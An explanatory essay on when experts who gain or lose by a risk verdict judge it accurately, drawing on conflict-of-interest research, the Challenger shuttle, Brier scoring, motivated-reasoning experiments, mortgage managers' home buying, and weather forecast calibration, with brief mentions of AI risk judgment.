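# When experts with a stake in the answer judge risk accurately: historical cases and AI

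## What it means for an interested expert to be right about a risk

An interested expert is someone who has real knowledge of a risk and gains or loses by what others conclude about it. Examples include a toxicologist at a chemical company, an engineer who certifies an employer's aircraft, an insurer who prices flood damage, and a consultant whose income depends on public alarm. The stake can be money, career, standing or loyalty, and it can favour a low or a high estimate of the danger. Some interested experts have judged risks accurately, some were wrong, and some knew the danger and hid it. Comparing them requires separating what they believed from what they said, and accurate judgment from luck.

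### Expertise and interest

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defined an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in a field and can apply them to new questions. He also allowed a weaker sense that includes anyone who thoroughly knows the evidence and what others in the field think of it, even if that person's own answer to the main question is wrong. The weaker sense suits the study of risk better, because the stronger one excludes anyone who was largely wrong about the main questions and so can't be used to study how often experts err.

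The clearest definition of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describes a conflict of interest as a situation in which a secondary interest might sway a professional's judgment about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include promotion, recognition and favours to colleagues as well as money. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, and the committee did not think it more corrupting than the rest. A conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. That makes sense for rule-makers, who have to act before the outcome is known and can rarely establish motives. It also means that showing that an expert has a conflict does not establish whether their judgment is accurate.

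A financial interest shifts conclusions on average. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* pooled comparisons of drug and device studies from 75 papers. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The usual checks of method did not explain the gap, because sponsored studies did no worse on most of them and did better on blinding, which means hiding from participants or researchers who received which treatment.

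We can infer little about any one study from an average like this. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of the trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, but so did 80% of those with mixed funding. The mixed group also had some industry money, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of industry funding. Still, many products that companies test do work, so the fact that a company's finding favours its product is weak grounds for calling the finding false.

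Experts with a stake can also err in the opposite direction from the one an outsider would guess. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, collected 63 animal studies of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, as a treatment for clogged arteries. Studies with industry money found smaller benefits than studies without it. One explanation they offer is that a firm which overrates a drug in animals goes on to pay for human trials that fail. However, the written conclusions favoured the drug more often in studies with industry money (18 of 19) than in those without (21 of 28). With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be chance, and only three of the 63 had industry funding alone. The result on size of benefit is firmer, and it is enough to show that industry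 funding does not determine which way a study errs.

### Ignorance, error and concealment

When an expert gives no warning of a real danger, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the expert didn't know about it, believed something false about it, or knew and said nothing.

Experts can be unaware of a risk without having a bad motive. A firm that tests a drug on 300 people will probably see no cases of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, and its scientists then have nothing to report.

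An expert is in error when the view they have formed is wrong. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman left open whether the managers sincerely believed their figure, but if they did, they were making a very large error.

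Concealment is a difference between what someone privately believes and what they publicly say. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that 63 to 83% of the temperature projections the oil company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate, about as good as those of independent researchers. The company's public statements contradicted these projections. But the projections and the statements came partly from different people, and the company's scientists published some of the projections in peer-reviewed papers, so the charge of concealment falls more on the firm than on the scientists.

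Observers confuse these failures for understandable reasons. People who know the outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was (hindsight bias), so ignorance looks like a cover-up. The opposite mistake is to assume that an expert who is not lying must be unbiased. Goldman points out that interests can distort sincere opinions as well as give people a reason to lie, and the National Academies note that even small gifts may influence decisions without the recipient knowing. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for weighing evidence in a way that leads to a welcome conclusion, usually without noticing. This produces error, so the expert's private notes would contain the same mistaken belief that the expert stated in public.

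In a paper on weather forecasting, *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) used "consistency" for the match between a forecast and what the forecaster really thinks, and "quality" for the match between the forecast and what then happens. A forecast can have either without the other, because a forecaster might honestly report a mistaken judgment, or misreport their judgment and happen to be right.

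### Calibration and the Brier score

A judgment of risk is a probability, and a single outcome rarely refutes a probability. An expert who gave a disaster a 1% chance may have been right even though the disaster happened. Checking an expert's accuracy therefore usually takes many judgments. An expert is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in ten events given a 10% chance occurs. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, applied this test to 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. The forecasts were informative, since rain was much rarer when the stated chance was low, but the forecasters needed to adjust their probabilities.

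Calibration alone does not show that a forecaster is an expert. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first predicts which days it will rain.

The Brier score tells them apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the notation of *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), with x for the forecast, y for the outcome and n for the number of cases:

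BS = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The forecaster who is always right about the rain scores 0; the one who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every figure.)

If an expert gives each of ten cases a 10% chance and one of them happens, the squared error is 0.01 for each of the nine that don't happen and 0.81 for the one that does, for an average of 0.09. A rival who gives each case a 1% chance has squared errors of 0.0001 and 0.9801, for an average of about 0.098. The rival understated the risk tenfold, but the score is worse by less than 0.01.

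A little algebra shows where the penalty comes from. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the score to expect is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can reduce it. Only the second part depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p equals q. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating an honest probability. Brier wanted a method of checking forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or play the system. But with a true chance of 10%, the first part is 0.09 and the rival's error adds only 0.0081. For rarer events, the difference in scores nearly disappears. If the true chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100, the engineers' figure would have an expected score of 0.0099 and the managers' figure 0.0100, although the two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

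Chance easily outweighs differences that small. If each of the ten cases really has a 10% chance, there is about a 35% probability that none of them happens, in which case the rival who said 1% gets the better score. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows through simulations that, in a small sample, even someone who gives the exact probability of every case can score worse than someone who waits for the outcomes and then assigns their average frequency to every case.

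Even 10,000 cases may be too few to show which of two forecasts of a rare event is right. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared a forecast of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 3,000. The higher figure is close to what seismologists estimated for a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck. Serafini and colleagues assumed that the higher forecast was exactly right and that there were 10,000 cases to test it on, which would produce about ten events. They preferred one forecast only if the difference in scores was larger than chance could readily explain. Using the Brier score, they could not choose between the forecasts 79% of the time and chose the correct one 21% of the time. History offers far fewer than 10,000 comparable cases for shuttle launches or new technologies.

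The Brier score has another weakness, which matters when judging experts who offer reassurance. If the true chance of an event is 10%, it ranks a forecast of 0% above a forecast of 25%, because 0 is closer to 10 than 25 is. *The problem with the Brier score* calls the zero forecast a disaster, since it rules out something that happens fairly often. An alternative is the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Anyone who declares an event impossible therefore receives an infinite penalty if it happens. The logarithmic score also did somewhat better in the earthquake comparison, though it gave no verdict 70% of the time. Serafini and colleagues argue that the choice of score should depend on how the forecast will be used. Where false confidence can lead to deaths, there is a good case for the harsher logarithmic score.

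### Five conditions

Goldman thinks a record of past successes may be the best evidence an outsider can have about an expert, and also that outsiders seldom have it. For rare dangers the record often does not exist. Counting heads is a poor substitute, since a second expert adds little if he merely repeats the first, and a whole field can share one bias. What remains is to look at the circumstances in which an expert forms a judgment. Five of them may explain why some interested experts get risks right:

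- The direction and size of the stake determine whether an expert gains by a low estimate, a high one or an accurate one, and how strong the temptation is.
- The speed of feedback, meaning how soon news of the outcome reaches the person who made the judgment, limits how much that person can learn from mistakes.
- Independent verification is a check by someone whom the checked party neither chooses, pays nor can dismiss.
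- Access to internal data matters because often only the organisation that creates a risk holds the measurements and test results that would reveal it.
- Professional norms are duties that an occupation, and not an employer, sets for its members and backs with sanctions or reputation.

Research on intuition supports the case for feedback. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) concludes that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its patterns, and that the person's confidence is not a reliable guide. The argument for the other conditions relies more on history, and different conditions may address different failures. Better data can correct ignorance without preventing concealment. A professional duty to speak up may reduce concealment, but it doesn't help when an engineer sincerely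 believes a false figure and so has nothing to disclose.

The historical cases differ in which conditions were present. Insurers and actuaries lose money when they are wrong, as do people who bet on prediction markets. With leaded petrol, one side held the exposure data. Asbestos manufacturers and the maker of the painkiller Vioxx had their own studies showing harm. In the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, assumptions were wrong and an inspector was on the company's payroll. Only the case of expert judgment about the risks of artificial intelligence is still unresolved. Writers on the subject also often cite oil companies' climate projections, tobacco science, the Challenger launch and the first atomic test. Before that test, physicists on the bomb project calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might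 Blow Up the World*.

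## How the direction and size of a stake change a risk judgment

A stake can affect who takes a job and stays in it, which evidence those people look for, how much weight they give to what they find, and what they report. The effects before the report change what experts believe, while only the effect on the report can make them say something different from what they believe. Punishing false statements can bring what experts say closer to what they believe, but it does little to correct a false belief.

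### Who takes the job and who stays

People who think a product is too dangerous to sell seldom apply for jobs selling it, and employees who come to think so tend to leave. A firm's experts can therefore be more optimistic than the rest of their profession even if none of them has lied or reasoned badly. Suppose a chemical carries a 10% risk of some harm. Of 100 toxicologists, half honestly put the risk at 5% and half at 15%, so their average is correct. If 40 of the optimists but only 10 of the pessimists take jobs with the manufacturer, the average estimate among its staff is 7%. An outsider who asked all 50 would find that four in five put the risk at 5%, half its true level.

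Employers may add to the effect. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, the economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong suggested, without testing the idea, that firms heavily exposed to risky mortgages may even have preferred over-optimistic staff because they cost less to motivate. Selection can also favour alarm, since people who think a danger is grave are the most likely to join a group or consultancy that fights it.

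It is hard to tell how a stake affects people's judgment when they choose the stake themselves. Practising lawyers' forecasts of their own cases lean towards their own side, but Spamann (2024) notes that lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so they may have favoured that side before they had a stake in it. Researchers avoid this problem by assigning sides at random.

### What a randomly assigned side does to belief

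Spamann had law students prepare a mock Supreme Court argument of a real case and randomly assigned their roles. Over 50% of the students assigned to argue for the petitioner, the party that had brought the case to the Court, predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those assigned to the other side. Students who played the justices fell in between. The students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case.

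Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues studied the same bias using a lawsuit for $100,000 in damages over a road accident. Two students, one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant, read the same 27 pages of testimony and reports. Each predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and earned money or points towards a grade if the prediction was close. They then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees rising every five minutes. On average, plaintiffs predicted almost twice as large an award as defendants did. Slanting a prediction gained the students nothing and could lose them the reward for accuracy, so they probably believed their predictions.

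Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to selective evaluation of information. In one experiment, some pairs learned their sides before reading the case file and others only afterward. Pairs who knew beforehand disagreed more about the judge's award, which suggests that much of the bias enters while people are reading. The effect is probably smaller than it first looked, since a 2019 replication found it about half as large, according to the literature review in Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), *Self-Persuasion*.

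Listing the weaknesses in one's own case can reduce the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the accident case with 49 pairs of business students and asked about half of the pairs to do this before negotiating. Without the exercise, plaintiffs' predictions of the judge's award exceeded defendants' by an average of $21,783, a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With the exercise, the gap shrank to $4,676 and 4% failed to settle. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think themselves immune.

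Students negotiating for the first time might be unusually easy to sway, so Schwardmann and colleagues studied skilled debaters at four international competitions. The tournaments randomly assigned each team to support or oppose a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and gave teams 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the speeches, the researchers asked debaters for the probability that certain factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would have helped one side. The study included 473 debaters from 58 countries and covered 19 motions.

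The researchers offered a cash prize under a rule that works like the Brier score, so debaters had a reason to be honest. Before the debaters learned their sides, the two groups had the same beliefs on average. Fifteen minutes afterwards, the groups were 7 percentage points apart on the factual statements, each leaning towards the answers that favoured its side. They were also 6 points apart on how likely each side was to win the debates in other rooms, which their own skill could not affect.

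Those gaps are modest, about a fifth of the average effect in comparable laboratory studies when measured on a common scale. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did not reliably narrow them. At the online competitions, the researchers set the prize at either €5 or €50, and the larger sum made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias as less experienced ones on factual statements, but just as much when judging which side had the stronger case. The bias persisted even though knowledge of it was available among debaters. The competitions' adjudicators, most of them debaters themselves, predicted the bias and roughly how large it would be.

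Schwardmann and colleagues also measured how one-sided the preparation was. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance statistically accounted for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. The rest presumably comes from how debaters weighed what they found, or from something the surveys did not capture.

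These experiments show that a stake in a conclusion can change sincere belief within minutes, even when people are paid to be accurate. They are weaker evidence of how large the change would be in a professional judgment of risk. The factual statements in the debates had close to even odds of being true, so a 7-point shift there does not translate directly to a danger with a true probability of 1%. The experiments also did not vary how much people stood to gain from their side of the case, so they do not show how quickly bias grows with the stake.

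### Mortgage managers and their own houses

After a disaster, experts who profited from the risk have a strong reason to say they did not see it coming. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used evidence other than experts' own accounts to test whether managers in mortgage securitisation had foreseen the American housing crash of 2007–2009. Their industry bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, which helped to feed the boom before the crash. Managers who privately expected a crash had good reason to protect the money they had in their own homes, whatever they told their clients.

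The researchers drew 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They gave extra weight to the firms most prominent in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. Many of these managers priced mortgage securities, so they were as close to the evidence as anyone. The researchers compared them with 400 equity analysts who followed large companies other than homebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of housing. Public records showed what all 1,200 people bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

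In 2004–2006, the last years of the boom, the managers gave up homes no faster than the analysts did, and they bought more. In 2005, the managers bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one about 12 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, the difference from the analysts was statistically significant, but the difference from the lawyers was not. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where prices rose and fell more steeply, than in New York, though the Californian comparison rested on only 52 people.

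Cheng and colleagues then compared each person's home trades with keeping the homes they owned in 2000 and never trading again. All three groups did worse than if they hadn't traded. The managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. They also did worse than the lawyers, but that difference could be chance. Among the managers, those on the sell side, who issued the securities, did 6 percentage points worse than those on the buy side, who invested in them. If the sellers had been the first to know that a crash was coming, they should have done better with their own homes than their customers did.

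Cheng and colleagues also considered whether the managers knew houses were overpriced but bought nicer ones anyway because their incomes had grown. The managers' average income on mortgage applications had risen by 37% since the early 2000s, against 16% for the analysts. But if they had known that the good years would soon end, they should have bought cheaper houses relative to their income. Instead, the average price they paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income. They also borrowed about the same share of the price as the other groups, so there is no sign that they were shifting the risk of a crash to their lenders.

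This evidence suggests that the managers were sincerely wrong about house prices in general, though the researchers note some limits. The managers were not subprime borrowers, the people with weak credit whose loans set off the crisis, so their house purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of those loans. Emails that came out in lawsuits show some people in the business calling the securities garbage, but a manager could have believed that and still not have expected prices to fall across the country. The property records also leave out the rest of a household's finances, and some managers may have bet against housing in other ways, although doing so was difficult and costly. Perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available at the time, in which case the managers were wrong without being biased.

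The study also can't show why the managers were so confident, because its comparison of the two sides of the business fits three explanations. Pay that rewarded optimism may have distorted their beliefs, or groupthink may have. Or the people most hopeful about housing may have chosen jobs selling mortgage securities.

### From belief to report

When an expert does know the risk, a stake can still affect the report. A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, shows how. Let p be the risk that the evidence supports and r the risk that the expert reports. The expert chooses r to make this total as small as possible:

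k(r − p)² + s·r

The first term is the cost of being caught wrong, which grows with the square of the misstatement, and k sets how heavy that cost is. The second term is the stake in reassurance. When s is positive, the expert loses something for every bit of risk reported. Setting the derivative, 2k(r − p) + s, to zero gives the best report from the expert's point of view:

r = p − s/(2k)

Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 10%, so p = 0.10, and the stake is s = 0.02. With a light penalty, k = 0.25, the expert reports 6%. With a penalty four times as heavy, k = 1, the expert reports 9%. A negative s means the expert has a stake in raising alarm, as the US Air Force did over the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Such an expert exaggerates the risk, reporting 14% when s = −0.02 and the penalty is light.

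In this model, the size of the stake matters only relative to the penalty, so doubling both leaves the expert's report unchanged. An expert who has a lot of money at stake but is much more likely to be found out may therefore be more truthful than one with little at stake. Penalties tend to be light for long-tail risks, because the losses appear years or decades after the exposure and the expert may have retired by then.

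Small distortions also carry little penalty. With k = 0.25, shading the report by one percentage point adds a penalty of 0.000025 and gains the expert 0.0002, eight times as much. Because the penalty grows with the square of the distortion while the gain grows only in proportion to it, even a slight stake moves the report a little. The size of the move, s/(2k), is the same for large and small risks, so it is most serious for rare dangers. An expert who would report 6% when the evidence supports 10% would do best to report 0% when the evidence supports 3%.

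An expert with no stake (s = 0) would report p exactly, as under the Brier score. But p is the probability the expert believes the evidence supports. If selection or motivated reasoning has already lowered p from 10% to 5%, a heavier penalty only moves the expert's report closer to 5%.

### Whether very high stakes remove errors of reasoning

A heavy enough penalty for being wrong might also make people think harder and so correct the belief itself. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea by giving 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that people commonly get wrong. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, a normal sum for such experiments. Others could earn about $130, which was more than the typical participant's monthly income. The researchers varied only the reward for accuracy and gave no one a reason to prefer a particular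 answer.

In one problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who do not. A woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, because healthy women with false alarms far outnumber the few women with cancer. People usually give a much higher figure. When this problem and a similar one about car accidents were presented in percentages, only 11% of answers came within five percentage points of the correct one.

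With the very large bonus, students spent about 40% longer on each question, so they evidently believed the bonus was real and tried harder. Overall, their answers hardly improved. The share of correct responses rose from 38% to about 48% on puzzles where the main obstacle is a tempting first answer, but on the other five kinds of task, the researchers could not distinguish the results from those with the ordinary bonus. Error rates under the highest stakes still ranged from roughly 40% to 90%. Sixty-eight economists and students of experimental economics had predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter when the bonus went from ordinary to very large.

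Enke and colleagues conclude that extra effort helps people resist a hasty answer but does not give them a method they lack. We can therefore infer less from the finding about experts, who often have the method. A toxicologist or an actuary, for example, may know how to combine a base rate with a test result. For risks where no one has an established method, such as those of a new technology, experts are closer to the students' position. The mortgage managers are another reason not to rely on accuracy stakes, since they misjudged the housing market with their own money, and a house is a large part of most households' wealth.

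### Why a statement against interest carries more weight

An outsider who knows the direction of an expert's stake can use it to interpret what the expert says, with the same kind of calculation as in the screening problem. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a chemical plant is dangerous, and an engineer at the plant would lose by saying that it is. If the plant is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that the engineer would give a warning. Otherwise the engineer would say that it is safe, out of ignorance, error or concealment. If the plant is not dangerous, the chance of a warning is only 5%.

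In a hypothetical group of 100 such plants, engineers at the 20 dangerous plants give 10 warnings, and engineers at the 80 safe plants give 4. Of the 14 warnings, 10 are correct, so a warning raises the outsider's estimate from 20% to about 71%. Engineers at the other 86 plants give reassurances, but 10 of those plants are dangerous, so a reassurance lowers the estimate only to about 12%.

| What the outsider hears | Dangerous plants | Safe plants | Chance that the plant is dangerous |
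|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Reassurance | 10 | 76 | 12% |

The warning raises the estimate so much because it is ten times as likely when the plant is dangerous as when it is safe. Reassurance is common in both cases, so it does little to distinguish them. The pattern reverses for an expert with a stake in raising alarm. For example, a safety consultant might warn about 95% of dangerous plants and 50% of safe ones. A warning from this consultant would raise the estimate only from 20% to about 32%, while a reassurance would lower it to about 2%.

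The calculation holds only if the outsider has identified the stake correctly. An engineer who has a grievance against the employer, or a book to sell, can gain from giving a warning. If such motives raised the rate of false warnings from 5% to 25%, a warning would move the estimate to only 33%. The direction of a stake can also be mixed, as it may be for an employee of an AI company who owns its shares and calls its technology dangerously powerful. And a statement against interest can be sincere but mistaken, so the 4 false warnings in the example could all have come from honest engineers.

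Selection can make experts' reassurances less informative. Suppose the company has gradually lost the engineers who worry most, and those who remain would warn about only 10% of dangerous plants and 1% of safe ones. A warning is still ten times as likely for a dangerous plant as for a safe one, and it still raises the outsider's estimate that the plant is dangerous from 20% to 71%. But a reassurance now lowers that estimate only to about 19%, so the outsider learns almost nothing from it.

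## Fast feedback and regular environments

An expert who wants to be accurate still needs a way to find out when they are wrong. That can take less than an hour for a cook who misjudges an oven, or longer than the rest of a career for an engineer who misjudges the life of a dam. Fast feedback isn't always enough, since some people learn every outcome promptly for decades and never improve.

### When experience produces skill

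In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why experience makes some professionals accurate and others merely confident. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who decide well under pressure, and Kahneman much of his running experiments in which intuitive judgment was often flawed. They agreed on most points, including the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in memory and brings the answer to mind.

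Recognition therefore needs both a regular environment and a chance to learn its patterns. A regular environment contains valid cues, which are signs reliably followed by the same outcomes, but it can still be uncertain. Poker is regular even though good players lose many hands, because a good bet pays off over many games.

Fire commanders meet both conditions. In 1986, Klein and two colleagues found that commanders at a fire usually thought of only one plan, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined carrying out the plan, and changed or dropped it if it wouldn't work. They could do this because they had learned from more than a decade of real and imagined fires how flames spread and what a house looks like before it collapses.

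Experts can judge accurately without being able to name the cues they use. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and turned it into a training course.

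Stock pickers get feedback every trading day, but they lack valid cues. If public information reliably showed which share was about to rise, buyers would already have bid up its price. Long-range political forecasters also do badly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts for some fifteen years and found that they predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. That may be right, but people who forecast events many years away also get little practice, so we can't tell from Tetlock's result alone which of the two conditions was missing.

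### Skill that stops at the edge of the routine

In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on which occupations develop expertise. He found it in livestock and soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Predictable outcomes, long experience and good feedback, such as the claims data available to actuaries, helped to separate the groups. So did judging stable things such as soil rather than people.

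Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may judge "hard" figures such as unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. An experienced firefighter may never have had the chance to learn how a skyscraper burns when the heat shielding on its supports is damaged.

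Fractionated expertise is a particular problem for judgments of risk. An engineer may earn a reputation on faults that turn up every week, then be asked about a failure that nobody in the firm has ever seen. Colleagues will probably trust the engineer's answer because of that reputation, though it comes from a different task.

People have no inner signal that distinguishes an intuition based on skill from one based on a crude shortcut, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, so several weak reports that repeat one another can make someone very sure. In studies that Larrick and Feiler (2015) review in *Expertise in Decision Making*, people who were 90% confident of a prediction were typically right about 70% of the time. Events that Tetlock's political experts called absolutely certain failed to happen 25% of the time, according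 to an article by the forecaster Nate Silver that Curry (2012) excerpted in *The weatherman is not a moron*.

Even accurate feedback may not reduce confidence. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He knew this but still felt he could tell how well each new candidate would do.

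Other environments have regularities that mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls them wicked and gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and did not wash his hands between patients. Many of them then fell ill. This prompt feedback repeatedly confirmed his judgment, but he was giving them the disease. In safety work, feedback can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a correct warning look mistaken. If an engineer's warning leads a company to replace a part that would have failed, no failure occurs, and the engineer seems to have been too anxious.

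### How little a safe record proves

Severe accidents are rare in most industries, so an expert can work for years without seeing one. Some simple arithmetic shows how little can be learned from that. Suppose every trial, such as a flight or a dose of a drug, carries the same independent chance p of an accident. The probability of n safe trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the accident rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

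(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 safe trials, the risk per trial is probably below 3/300, or 1%, but the record isn't long enough to tell whether it is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2 million.

NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one before Challenger, which puts the 95% upper limit on the chance of loss per flight at about 12%. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79% chance if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and was almost certain if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right. The flight record gave almost no reason to prefer either figure. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' estimate from the flight record alone.

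Personal experience can mislead people when accidents are rare. If skipping a safety check carries a 1% chance of an accident, a technician who skips it 50 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing one. Most technicians who do this will save time without an accident and wrongly conclude that the check is unnecessary.

The 3/n rule also assumes that all the trials are alike. When a company changes a design or runs its equipment harder, the older trials are less relevant. A new technology may have no relevant trials at all. AI experts can soon check a forecast about next year's models, but they have no record of past catastrophes to check the gravest forecasts against.

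### Near misses and component failures

Experts can partly make up for the lack of accidents by counting the more frequent events that lead to them. The accident rate equals the rate of these events multiplied by the share that end in accidents. Suppose aircraft come dangerously close to each other on 50 flights in every million, and one such encounter in 100 ends in a collision. The risk of a collision is then 1 in 2 million flights. Controllers can measure the number of close encounters within months and quickly see whether a new procedure reduces it. The one-in-100 figure is much harder to establish because collisions almost never happen.

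Engineers can also test parts. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each fails once in every 100 times that operators need it. A few thousand tests will establish that rate fairly well. If the pumps fail independently, they will fail together once in 10,000 times. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood knocks out both, the true risk is about eleven times as high. Testing each pump separately in a dry building would never reveal the flood risk, so the calculation is accurate only if the failures are in fact independent.

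People can also read a near miss as proof of safety. Before a rubber seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed, hot gas had eroded the same kind of seal on earlier shuttle flights. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

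Counts of near misses also have weaknesses. They depend on people reporting them, so a manager who punishes bad news will hear little of it, and a plant with honest reporting may look more dangerous than its neighbour. The near misses counted must also be relevant to the accident being predicted. A refinery where few workers slip or fall may still be close to an explosion, because wet floors and overfilled tanks have different causes.

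### Weather forecasters and the temptation to predict rain

Weather forecasters predict rain every day, learn the outcome the next day, and can build up thousands of cases in a career. Their employers have different interests, but they forecast the same weather using much of the same government data. If fast feedback were enough to ensure accurate reports, the accuracy of their forecasts should hardly depend on who pays them.

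The US National Weather Service has included rain probabilities in its public forecasts since 1965. The forecasters Brier studied at its predecessor in 1950 had been far too sure of rain, but Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. A 1981 review sponsored by the Office of Naval Research (abstract in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities*, 2023) rated weather forecasters "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically had several years' practice in assessing probabilities. The agency also scored its own forecasts, and *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary*, by Cooley, Zbar and colleagues, recorded gradual improvement for temperature and rain between 1973 and 1978.

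The Weather Channel is a commercial broadcaster that needs an audience. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 of its online forecasts with rain gauge records, covering 42 places across the United States over 14 months. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low ones were not. When the same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. On average, same-day forecasts were 8.6 percentage points too high in the warm half of the year and 2.9 points too high in the cool half.

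A commercial motive could produce this pattern. People soon forget carrying an umbrella on a dry day, but they blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. That gives forecasters a reason to raise a 5% chance of rain and little reason to raise a 60% one. Curry quotes Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, as telling Silver that if its rain forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble".

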